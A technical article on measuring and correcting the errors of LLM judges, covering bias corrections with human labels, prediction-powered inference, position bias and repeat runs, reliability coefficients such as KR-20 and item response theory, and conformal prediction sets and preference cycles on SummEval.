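GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already mostly right, so correcting it with few labels added more error from noise than it removed from bias. With four times as many labels, the correction helped.

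The same approach works for graded scales, but the evaluator must estimate how often the judge gives each grade to answers of each true grade. A six-point scale requires 30 such rates, compared with two for pass/fail. On any scale, the method treats the human labels as correct, so mistakes in the labels carry over into the corrected score.

### When human labels alone are better

An evaluator with 200 labeled answers could also ignore the judge and report the share that people passed. For a system that is right 70% of the time, this gives an interval of ± 6.4 points, narrower than the ± 9.4 points from the correction above.

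Lee and colleagues calculate that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for the correction to be the better choice, even with unlimited test answers. At 0.90, the correction is better for true pass rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, so whether the correction is better depends on the task as well as the judge.

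The standard correction does poorly here partly because it uses the labels only to learn about the judge. If the labeled answers are a random sample of the test answers, they are also direct evidence about the system. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses this evidence. It takes the judge's pass rate on the test answers and subtracts the amount by which the judge overstated the pass rate on the labeled ones. A tuned version, PPI++, weights the judge's contribution:

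t = h + λ × (p_test − p_labeled)

Here h is the share of labeled answers that people passed, and p_test and p_labeled are the judge's pass rates on the two sets. When λ is 0, the estimate relies on human labels alone, and when λ is 1, it is plain PPI. A good choice of λ gives a poor judge little weight. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI has a smaller variance than the standard correction in large samples. Applying their formulas to the example with 1,000 test answers and 200 random labels gives these intervals:

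| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Standard correction | ± 9.4 points |
| Human labels alone | ± 6.4 points |
| PPI | ± 6.2 points |
| PPI++ | ± 5.3 points |

A more accurate judge saves more human labels. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that system A beats system B in the worked example, with a 95% interval around the five-point gap that excludes zero. This takes about 1,340 labels across the two systems with human labels alone. With unlimited judged answers as well, it takes about 930 human labels using the standard correction with separate error rates, or about 550 using PPI++. All three figures assume that the estimated gap is exactly five points, so a careful evaluator would collect more.

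This calculation is best done before anyone starts labeling. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows how to choose the numbers of human and LLM ratings for a target statistical power. In Kim's design, the judge rates every item and people rate a subsample, with more human ratings for the kinds of items on which the judge predicts human ratings poorly.

### Checking J before trusting a comparison

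At 200 labels per system, calibrating the judge separately on ten systems takes 2,000 labels, while a shared calibration set takes 200. But sharing is safe only if the judge makes the same errors on every system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, proposes two checks before trusting a corrected comparison. J should be large enough on each system to give stable estimates, and the difference in J between the systems, ΔJ, should be close to zero.

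A small J magnifies any distortion in the observed gap, because a shared correction divides that gap by J. At a J of 0.3, one point of distortion becomes 3.3 points after correction. Fiedler simulated comparisons between two systems with a true gap of five points and a J of 0.3 on the weaker system. When J was 0.6 on the stronger system, the shared correction was further from the true gap than the raw scores were, and its intervals contained the true gap less often.

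Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct choice. The gold labels came from the benchmark's answer key. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, as a team might if it had already labeled its current model's answers and wanted to test a challenger. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

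| | Math | Biology | Law | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma / on Qwen | 0.40 / 0.52 | 0.09 / 0.38 | 0.14 / 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.45 |
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 | +2.6 | +1.2 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 | −12.7 | +2.5 | +9.3 |
| Shared correction | −8.9 | −33.0 | +12.6 | +20.8 |
| Separate corrections | −3.7 | −0.2 | −13.0 | −7.3 |
| PPI++ | −0.9 | +14.9 | +1.1 | +4.4 |

In biology, Gemma was better, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. Separate corrections avoided this confident mistake, but their interval ran from −64 to +53. PPI++ used the same number of labels as the shared correction and correctly put Gemma ahead, though it overestimated the lead. The problem was detectable in advance from both checks, because J was close to zero on Gemma and the interval for ΔJ clearly excluded zero.

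In law, the judge overstated both models' pass rates by about 39 points. These errors happened to cancel, so the raw comparison between the models was almost exactly right.

The ΔJ check can miss errors that affect rankings. On math, the interval for ΔJ included zero, but both the raw scores and the shared correction put Gemma significantly behind a model it actually matched. One reason is a lack of data, since even about 430 labeled answers per model left the estimate of ΔJ uncertain by about 13 points in either direction.

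The check can also miss a difference in how leniently the judge treats two systems, because J adds sensitivity and specificity together. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 on one system, and 0.95 and 0.80 on another. J is 0.75 on both, so ΔJ is zero. But if each system is right 70% of the time, their observed rates are 62.5% and 72.5%, because the judge is more lenient towards the second.

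Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately can reveal differences that ΔJ misses. In Fiedler's data, Mistral Large's sensitivity in math differed between the two models by 6 points, and its specificity in engineering differed by 16 points. Both differences were statistically significant, although neither ΔJ was. However, with Gemma 4 31B as the judge in math, none of these differences was significant, and the shared correction still put Gemma 3 significantly behind. Failing these checks is a good reason to weaken a claim, but passing them does not make a shared correction safe, especially when the systems are close.

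The checks also reduce the savings from sharing, because they need labeled answers from every system. The savings come later, if the judge's error rates prove stable and the team reuses them.

### When labeled items differ from test items

Evaluators often include many bad answers in a calibration set to study the judge's mistakes, so its mix of good and bad answers differs from the test set's. The standard correction can handle this difference. Sensitivity depends only on the good answers and specificity only on the bad ones, so changing the mix changes neither. Lee and colleagues show that PPI lacks this protection. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 60% of a calibration set that is half good and half bad, overstating the pass rate by 10 points. On a test set where the true rate is 70%, it passes 72%. PPI subtracts the 10 points and gives 62%, while the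 standard correction gives the correct 70%.

Neither method is safe if the judge's error rates change. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web agents' runs with expert labels. In that analysis, three judges had a sensitivity of 0.84 to 0.88 on the shortest third of runs but 0.18 to 0.48 on the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since harder tasks can also take longer. Either way, an agent that takes long routes to success will lose points even if the judge doesn't know which agent it is grading.

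One remedy, suggested by Lee and colleagues, is to correct the scores for short and long answers separately and then average the results. When several features matter, this quickly requires many more labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated runs that varied in length, task type and tool use, which gave 48 combinations. With 600 labels, only 21% of test runs fell into combinations with at least five good and five bad labeled examples, and the corrected scores were off by 19 points on average. With 4,800 labels, the average error was still 8 points.

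Labeling a random 12% of the test runs worked much better, bringing the average error down to about 2 points. The evaluator predicts every run's gold label from the judge's verdict and features such as length. For each run that people label, the evaluator then adds the prediction's error, divided by the run's probability of being chosen. At 12%, each labeled run's error counts about eight times, to stand in for the runs that nobody labeled. Errors in the predictions cancel out on average, however the judge's error rates vary.

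In another simulation with four agents, Ameur and colleagues gave the standard correction the exact error rates for the calibration runs. The correction never recovered the agents' true order in 250 attempts, and its 95% intervals contained the true score only 1.6% of the time. With random labels, the intervals contained the true score about 94% of the time. These simulations still need confirmation on real agents with live judges.

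Many evaluators will check the result as labels come in and stop once one system is clearly ahead, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for only one look. When Ameur and colleagues recomputed such intervals after each of up to 3,000 runs, all of the intervals contained the true score in only 54% of simulations. A confidence sequence, a type of interval designed for repeated looks, contained the true score throughout in 99.5% of simulations. It is wider than an ordinary interval and assumes that the agent does not change during labeling.

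## Repeatability and reliability coefficients

Correcting for a judge's errors requires human labels, but rerunning the judge does not, so evaluators often report how consistent a judge is instead of how accurate it is. Consistency does not show that the verdicts are sound, because a judge can be consistently wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too high.

### Repeats and order swaps

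To measure test-retest reliability, an evaluator gives the judge the same item several times, with the same prompt, settings and answer order, and checks how often the verdict stays the same. Response caching has to be off, or the software will return the first reply again. This test detects only the random part of the judge's error.

If the judge compares two answers, the evaluator can also swap their order. A judge that responds only to content will pick the same answer both times. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the judge picks a different answer after the swap, and position bias is its tendency to favor the answer in one position.

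A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict 100% of the time when the answers are repeated in the same order, but swapping their order always changes the winner. If the evaluator always shows system A first, A wins every comparison, and repeating the comparisons won't reveal the bias.

*Reliability without Validity* ran both tests on 17 judges at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. It measured test-retest reliability with Krippendorff's alpha over three to five runs. On MT-Bench, eight judges scored above 0.95. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave their majority verdict on more than 99% of runs but also had a position bias above 0.10, which counts as severe in the study.

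| Judge | Test-retest (MT-Bench) | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges and also the most biased, though the size of its bias is uncertain. The study defines position bias as the distance between the first slot's win rate and 50%. If a judge sees every pair in both orders and never declares a tie, that distance cannot exceed half its flip rate, but Qwen's reported bias is slightly larger than its whole flip rate. The reported figure may instead be the gap between the two slots' win rates. In that case, Qwen picked its favored slot about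 60% of the time, not the 69% implied by the study's definition.

### Separating position bias from noise

Qwen and Minimax have almost the same flip rate on MT-Bench, but the study's figures imply that two identical runs disagree on about 1% of items for Qwen and 11% for Minimax. Order therefore explains nearly all of Qwen's flips, while run-to-run noise could explain more than half of Minimax's.

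A flip rate alone often cannot separate these causes. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compares two simple models of a judge. If a judge has a real preference and picks the answer it prefers with probability p on each run, a swap changes its verdict with probability

2p(1 − p)

which is never more than 50%. If a judge ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability q, the probability is

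q² + (1 − q)²

which is never less than 50%. Only a flip rate above 50% rules out noise as the sole cause. The study estimated that a Gemma judge followed the first slot 88% of the time, which implies a flip rate of about 79%. Its Llama and Qwen judges were below 50%, so their flips could have come from noise, a milder position bias or both.

Repeated runs help separate the effect of a change in a judge's setup from random variation. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) measures how much each change alters the judge's verdicts, then subtracts the disagreement between identical runs. The same subtraction works for order swaps. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the judge model JEV picked the same winner on 98.6% of 493 repeated requests, but swapping the order changed 8.8% of its verdicts in one study and 8.5% in another. Subtracting the 1.4% disagreement between repeats leaves about seven points of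 each flip rate due to order.

JEV favoured the second slot in the first study and showed almost no position bias in the other, although the flip rates were nearly equal. Position bias can be near zero even when there are many flips, if they go in both directions. Evaluators should report both the flip rate and the direction of the bias. The 12 judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), for instance, kept their verdicts after a swap in only 64.8% of comparisons on average. They chose the first slot both times in 15.0% and the second slot both times in 4.2%. The remaining 16% presumably involved a tie in one order.

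Flip rates are harder to interpret when a judge can declare ties, because a judge that calls every pair equal never reverses a verdict but also never ranks the answers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found flip rates of 24% to 53% across four judges that had to choose a winner. When judges can also answer "equal", the study separates reversed verdicts from pairs that are tied in one order, tied in both, or won by the same answer twice.

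Position bias also depends on the material. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared news summaries. Of the 908 comparisons that the study counted as biased, the judge chose the second slot both times in 794 and the first slot both times in one. On MT-Bench, the same model had a modest position bias of 0.041. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the 2026 LLM judges it tested. Newer judges may be less prone to it, but a judge that shows no bias on one dataset may still show it on another.

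Averaging the judge's results over both orders removes the advantage an answer gets from its position, but it takes twice as many judge calls and does not recover the verdicts that the bias changed. Suppose system A should win 60% of comparisons against system B, and the judge picks the first answer regardless of content on 40% of pairs. A wins 76% of comparisons when shown first and 36% when shown second. The average is 56%, so A still leads, but its lead over B shrinks from 20 points to 12.

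### How many times to repeat

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the judge's majority verdict, with 2.9% on the 14 most stable pairs and 23.6% on the other 15. Yagubyan calls this percentage the flip rate, but it is different from the flip rate after a swap.

Two runs disagree about 18% of the time, calculated pair by pair from the paper's published figures. The paper's conclusion that about one in seven verdicts would change on a rerun is too low, because two runs disagree whenever either run, but not both, departs from the majority.

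Some of this disagreement may be position bias, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs. At temperature 0, average disagreement fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but one pair still reached 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to randomness in OpenAI's servers. A judge that always picked the same slot would also produce 50% disagreement if the order was still random.

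The study's separate evidence of position bias is weak. GPT-4o-mini favored answer A on 21 of the 29 pairs, but answer A always came from GPT-4o-mini, so the judge may have preferred its own answers.

A single run matched the judge's 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took 3 runs, and 95% took 11. On the 15 less stable pairs, 90% took 15 runs. Yagubyan recommends at least 10 runs at temperature 0, 20 for published research, and 50 for leaderboards and decisions to release a model.

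These numbers describe how many runs a judge needs to reach a stable verdict, not whether that verdict is correct. If the order of the answers is fixed, a judge that always picks the first one needs only one run, even when that answer is worse. Yagubyan's study is also a stress test because it used pairs of similar quality, and both of its judges came from one company.

Repeating runs on the same items is an inefficient way to make a score more precise. Suppose a judge as noisy as Yagubyan's compares two evenly matched systems on 100 pairs of answers. The standard error of the win rate is 5.0 points with one run per pair and 4.1 points with 11. Using the same 1,100 runs on 1,100 different pairs lowers it to 1.5 points. Many repeats make sense when individual verdicts matter, as in selecting training data, or when no more items are available.

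A few repeats are still useful for measuring the judge's random noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a design with one run per item cannot separate this noise from the judge's reactions to particular answers. But agreement between runs supports a claim about only one prompt and one model, according to *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on measuring the reliability of LLM ratings. When Yagubyan used a second prompt with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

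### Why a reliability coefficient depends on the answers

Educational testing has many coefficients for summarizing reliability, and most have the same basic form:

reliability = variance between answers / (variance between answers + error variance)

A reliability coefficient can be low because the judge is noisy or because the answers are too similar. Psychometricians call the second effect range restriction.

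Yagubyan's judges also graded each answer from 1 to 10. About 55% of the variance in these grades came from differences between answers and 45% from noise, which gives a reliability of about 0.55. It was this low partly because nearly all the answers were good, with average grades of 9.3 and 9.4. The differences between answers had a standard deviation of about 0.67 points, and the noise had one of 0.6. If the standard deviation between answers had been 2 points, the same noise would have given a reliability of 0.92.

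### KR-20 and error-free labels

The Kuder-Richardson coefficient, KR-20, dates from 1937 and measures whether the questions on an exam tend to rank students in the same order. Evaluators can apply it to a judge that marks answers against a checklist:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

Here K is the number of criteria, pⱼ is the share of answers that pass criterion j, and s² is the variance of the answers' total scores. Suppose half of the answers pass each of ten criteria, so the sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is 2.5. If the criteria are unrelated, the variance of the totals is also 2.5 and KR-20 is 0. If half of the answers pass every criterion and the rest pass none, the variance is 25 and KR-20 is 1.

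KR-20 is attractive because it needs no human labels and no second run, but its formula doesn't account for whether the verdicts are correct. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested what KR-20 measures by building 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten facts, and each answer contained a random selection of them, often with a related but different statement in place of a missing fact. Zhu therefore knew the correct verdict on every fact.

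Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and gave usable replies for 180 of them. Its verdicts on those answers were wrong 4.72% of the time, almost always because it accepted a fact that was missing. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free gold labels. A perfect judge would also score about 0.52, so this coefficient doesn't measure the judge's reliability.

The two coefficients nearly match partly by coincidence. If the judge's errors had been independent, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47, but they clustered in certain answers, which spread out the total scores and pushed the coefficient back up. With only 13 questions left in the sample, the 95% interval for the difference between the two coefficients runs from −0.07 to +0.07.

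Zhu's simulations give stronger evidence that KR-20 depends on the test. Each simulated answer contained its own share of the ten facts, drawn from a range centered on 50%. With a range of width 0, all answers are equally good apart from chance, while with a width of 0.8, their shares vary from 10% to 90%. The table shows the average KR-20.

| Judge's error rate | Width 0 | Width 0.4 | Width 0.8 |
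|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| 4.72% | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 10% | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 30% | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

At the real judge's error rate, KR-20 ranges from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on which answers the judge receives. The algebra explains why no one can work backwards from the coefficient to the judge. If the width is w and the judge gets each verdict wrong with probability e, the correlation between two criteria is

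r = (1 − 2e)² × w² / 3

and KR-20 is 10r / (1 + 9r). The width and the error rate matter only through the product (1 − 2e) × w. A width of 0.6 with 10% errors and a width of 0.8 with 20% errors both give a product of 0.48. KR-20 is about 0.45 in both cases, although one judge makes twice as many errors as the other.

Zhu addresses this by computing every coefficient a second time on gold labels, which shows the coefficients an error-free judge would have gotten on the same answers. The table does this for a test in which an answer needs five of the ten facts to pass.

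| Measure | Judge's verdicts | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Dependability index | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston-Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy against gold labels | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The dependability index compares how far answers' scores lie from the pass mark with the error in those scores. It runs from 0 to 1, so readers can easily mistake it for the probability of a correct decision. Livingston-Lewis accuracy estimates how often an answer's pass or fail on these ten facts would match its result on a much larger set of similar facts. An exam board may want that estimate, but someone checking a judge wants to know whether the judge marked these ten facts correctly.

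KR-20 matched across the two columns despite the judge's errors, so a match shows only that the coefficient can't distinguish this judge from a perfect one, not that the judge is accurate. Once an evaluator has gold labels, the judge's error rates are more informative. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of missing facts and rejected 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so those lines are the obvious ones to rewrite.

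The 93% accuracy covers only the 180 answers with usable replies. It drops to 80% if the 30 unusable replies count as errors.

### Varying the prompt with item response theory

Repeats and KR-20 keep the prompt fixed, so neither can show how much the verdicts depend on its wording. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) had seven judges grade the same material with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms.

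Item response theory is a way of analyzing exams that estimates students' abilities and the properties of the questions together. Here, the graded answers take the place of students and the prompt versions take the place of exam questions. The probability that an answer gets at least grade k is

P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

where θ is the answer's quality as the judge perceives it, βₖ is the quality at which a grade of k or higher becomes 50% likely, and α is how sharply the grades separate good answers from bad. Each prompt version has its own α and β, but θ stays the same across versions.

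The researchers derive two diagnostics from this model. One measures how much the variation in quality within each grade changes between prompt versions. The other, marginal reliability, is

ρ = variance of estimated θ / (variance of estimated θ + average uncertainty about θ)

If the variance is 0.7 and the uncertainty is 0.3, ρ is 0.7, which is the lowest value Choi and colleagues consider acceptable. They take a low ρ as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

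Zhu objects that ρ is another ratio that depends on the spread of the answers, so a low value may reflect the sample instead of the judge. Choi and colleagues' standard scale for θ, with a standard deviation of about 1, doesn't remove this dependence. If the answers are nearly alike, stretching their small differences to fill the scale also stretches the uncertainty, so ρ stays low.

Choi and colleagues' own results support the objection. When the judges decided whether lines of dialogue were understandable, all seven had a ρ between 0.34 and 0.53. Most of the lines were probably understandable, so the yes-or-no scale left little room to distinguish them. That explanation is more plausible than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash being unable to recognize an understandable sentence. The scale clearly matters, because when the same judges rated three other qualities of the same dialogues, ρ ranged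 from 0.57 to 0.87 with three grades and from 0.90 to 0.95 with five.

Comparing judges on the same answers keeps the sample fixed, but the judge with the highest ρ may still not be the one that agrees best with people. When the seven judges graded whether summaries were factually consistent with news articles, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest ρ, at 0.55, and the highest correlation with human ratings, at 0.75. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had the highest values of ρ, around 0.9, and the lowest correlations with human ratings, 0.61 and 0.55.

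A high ρ does not prove that a judge's verdicts are sound. On image evaluation, ρ was between 0.80 and 0.96, but the judges' grades barely correlated with human ratings. If a judge makes the same mistake with every version of a prompt, the statistical model counts the mistake as part of the answer's quality. Choi and colleagues guard against this by comparing judges with people in a second phase.

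Zhu's objection shows that a low ρ does not justify calling a model "incapable". Choi and colleagues suggest changing the rating scale when ρ is low, which would make little sense if the model were simply incapable. A low ρ is still a useful warning that this judge, with this prompt and scale, does not separate the tested answers well. If those answers resemble the ones it will grade in practice, its scores are a poor basis for ranking them, whatever the cause.

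Varying the prompt is still worthwhile, and Zhu proposes a way to do it that avoids the ratio. The judge would grade 210 answers with three wordings of the instructions, and the evaluator would report how much variance in the scores comes from the wording. In simulations, this detected a judge whose verdicts never changed on repeats but did change with the wording. Repeats alone would have given that judge a perfect reliability of 1. However, three wordings are too few for a precise estimate. The true variance due to wording was about 0.18, and the estimates from individual simulated studies had a standard deviation just as large.

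## Reliability on each scoring dimension

Many rubrics score several dimensions separately. A single agreement figure for the whole rubric cannot show whether the judge is reliable on each one. An evaluator who wants to claim that system A is more accurate, safer and clearer than system B needs evidence that the judge is reliable on all three dimensions.

### How pooling hides a weak dimension

Suppose a rubric has ten pass/fail criteria: six for clarity, three for safety and one for accuracy. People and the judge each grade 100 answers, and both pass half of them on every criterion.

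| Dimension | Decisions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 600 | 96% | 0.92 |
| Safety | 300 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | 100 | 52% | 0.04 |
| All decisions pooled | 1,000 | 91% | 0.83 |

The judge is barely better than chance on accuracy, although its pooled figures look excellent even after correcting for chance agreement. Its Youden's index for accuracy is 0.04, so a true ten-point lead would show up as 0.4 points. The verdicts may support the claim that A is safer and clearer, but they provide almost no evidence about accuracy.

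Pooling gives every decision the same weight, so clarity counts six times as much as accuracy. Averaging the three dimensions instead gives 81%, which still looks high. A stricter method counts the answers on which the judge matches people on all ten criteria. If the judge's errors are independent, that happens for only 35% of answers, but this figure doesn't show which dimension the errors are in. Comparing a single overall verdict per answer can also hide the problem. If people fail an answer for an invented fact and the judge fails it for a confusing sentence, the comparison counts that as agreement.

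The weak dimension is visible only in the separate rows, and each row needs enough labels of its own. In the example, only 100 of the 1,000 decisions are about accuracy, so the agreement figure for accuracy is uncertain by about ten points in either direction.

In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two LLM judges sorted 600 outputs by type of reasoning failure. They agreed on 71.3% overall and on 90.3% in the "no failure" category. Agreement was only 7.7% for needless work after reaching the right answer, and zero for an early error that spreads through later steps. The study marked those two categories as lower-confidence instead of relying on the overall figure.

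Reliability on a dimension can also change with the task. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared three judges on several metrics. For factual correctness, the judges' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 on question answering but 0.55 on summaries, which leave more room for interpretation.

### Conformal prediction sets

Much of the evidence on separate dimensions comes from news summaries released in *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). People rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether the sentences connect logically), consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency (whether the sentences are well formed) and relevance (whether the summary keeps the important content).

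Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, used 240 of these summaries, written by eight systems about 30 articles. Four judges graded every summary on each dimension. The researchers then applied conformal prediction, which turns a judge's grade into a set of grades that probably contains the human one. For each judge and dimension, it works as follows:

1. Split the summaries at random into 120 for calibration and 120 for testing.
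2. For each calibration summary, take the absolute difference between the judge's grade and the average human grade, rounded to a whole number.
3. Sort the 120 differences from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, the threshold q is the 109th, because 0.9 × 121 rounds up to 109.
4. For each test summary, form a set of all the grades within q of the judge's grade.

If q is 1 and the judge gives a 3, the set is {2, 3, 4}. On average across summaries, at least 90% of the sets will contain the human grade, provided that the calibration and test summaries come from the same source. The guarantee doesn't apply to each summary individually. It also holds for a terrible judge, which gets a large q and therefore wide sets. A set with all five grades always contains the human grade but doesn't help an evaluator narrow it down.

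The table shows the average number of grades in a set.

| Judge | Relevance | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.17 | 4.51 | 4.76 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.82 | 3.04 | 4.97 | 4.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.99 | 3.62 | 4.48 | 4.76 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 3.06 | 4.47 | 4.98 | 4.99 |

All 16 combinations reached the 90% target, but on consistency and fluency they did so by including nearly every grade. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the dimension matters more than the judge, and that any of the four judges can grade coherence and relevance reliably.

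The second conclusion is too strong. On coherence, the sets contained an average of 3.0 grades for Llama but about 4.5 for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral. When the judges compared summaries in pairs instead, Mistral's coherence ranking of the eight systems agreed with the human ranking on only about 15 of the 28 pairs of systems, which is close to chance. The other judges' rankings agreed with it on 22 to 24 pairs.

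### What the width of a set can show

Gupta and Kumar also interpret a wide set as a sign that a particular summary is hard to grade. But each judge has only one threshold per dimension, so the width depends entirely on the grade it gives:

| Threshold | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| q = 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| q = 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
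| q = 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Two summaries graded 3 get equally wide sets, even if one is easy to grade and the other is ambiguous. Sets are narrower for grades of 1 and 5 only because the scale ends there.

This changes how to interpret the paper's main evidence, a correlation of 0.58 between set width and the judge's error across all judges and dimensions. The method sets a large threshold for a judge on any dimension where it makes large errors, so the pooled correlation mostly reflects differences between dimensions. Within a dimension, the correlation falls to 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. These figures still combine four judges with different thresholds.

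Gupta and Kumar's strongest result for a single judge is a correlation of 0.65, for Qwen on consistency. Qwen's average set size suggests a threshold of 3, which would put four grades in the set when it awards a 1 or a 5 and five grades otherwise. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that 89% of the human consistency ratings in SummEval are fives. Qwen is therefore usually right when it gives a 5 and usually too harsh when it gives a 2, 3 or 4, but readers can infer this from the grade without the set size.

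The paper also argues that different judges have wide sets for the same summaries, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.38 on three of the four dimensions. But judges that give similar grades will have sets of similar width, whether or not they find the same summaries difficult. The highest correlation, 0.81, was between GPT-4o-mini and Mistral on fluency. Both judges' sets averaged 4.99 grades, so only about one set in a hundred was narrower than the full scale, and the correlation depends on one or two summaries per test. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) makes the related objection that one judge's interval reflects that judge's variability, not the uncertainty inherent in the item.

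Finding hard items requires more information than the grade. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, used the probabilities that a judge assigned to all five possible grades, so two summaries with the same grade can get different intervals. On SummEval, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both studies, the dimensions came out in a very different order:

| Measure | Relevance | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency |
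|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades in the set (Gupta and Kumar) | 3.17 | 4.51 | 4.76 | 4.99 |
| Interval width (Sheng and colleagues) | 1.97 | 2.62 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

The second row gives the interval width for one of the nine methods in the study, so only the order of the dimensions can be compared between rows. Consistency and fluency are the widest in the first row and the narrowest in the second, probably because people almost always give these dimensions a 5, while many LLM judges grade much lower. A set centered on the judge's grade has to be wide to include the human grade. The method used by Sheng and colleagues uses the calibration data to estimate where human grades usually fall, which corrects for this difference.

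A narrow interval also doesn't prove that a judge grades well. Under the first method, a judge that gave every summary a 5 without reading it would get sets of about three grades on consistency and fluency, smaller than those of any real judge in the study. Recalibration cut GPT-4o-mini's mean squared error on fluency from 3.91 to 0.44 by moving its grades to the right part of the scale. But its rank correlation with people rose only from 0.22 to 0.33, so it was still poor at telling more fluent summaries from less fluent ones.

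### Preference cycles

Gupta and Kumar's second diagnostic checks for preference cycles, which requires no human labels. A judge's verdicts form a cycle if it prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no ranking can satisfy all three. Eight summaries of an article form 56 groups of three, and a judge that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of them.

On coherence, the four judges' overall cycle rates were only 0.8% to 4.1%, but across judges and dimensions, 33% to 67% of articles had at least one cycle.

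These two findings conflict less than they seem to. Llama's 0.8% rate on coherence amounts to about 0.45 cycles per article. If these cycles were scattered at random, about 36% of articles would have at least one, close to the actual 33%. The share of articles with a cycle also depends on how many systems the judge compares. Sixteen systems give 560 groups of three, so the same 0.8% rate would put a cycle in nearly every article. An evaluator who reports this share should also report the number of systems.

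Mistral's cycles were more concentrated. At its 4.1% rate, randomly scattered cycles would appear in about 90% of articles, but half of the articles had none. One article had 17, more than the 14 expected if each verdict were a coin flip, so Mistral's ranking of those eight summaries is unreliable. The overall rate hides such cases. However, a few odd verdicts can create many cycles. In an otherwise consistent ranking of eight summaries, reversing the comparison between the best and worst creates six.

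A cycle shows that something is wrong, but not which verdict to change. Gupta and Kumar tried reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove all cycles, but the resulting rankings did not consistently improve on simple win rates. The judges also had to pick a winner every time, so some cycles may come from summaries of equal quality. A judge that always prefers the longer summary would give perfectly transitive verdicts, but they could still be wrong.

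The cycles are only weak evidence that some dimensions are harder than others. Averaged over the judges, the share of articles affected by cycles was 45% for coherence, 48% for relevance, 50% for consistency and 58% for fluency, but each judge's figure was based on just 30 articles.

### Repeatable but not distinct

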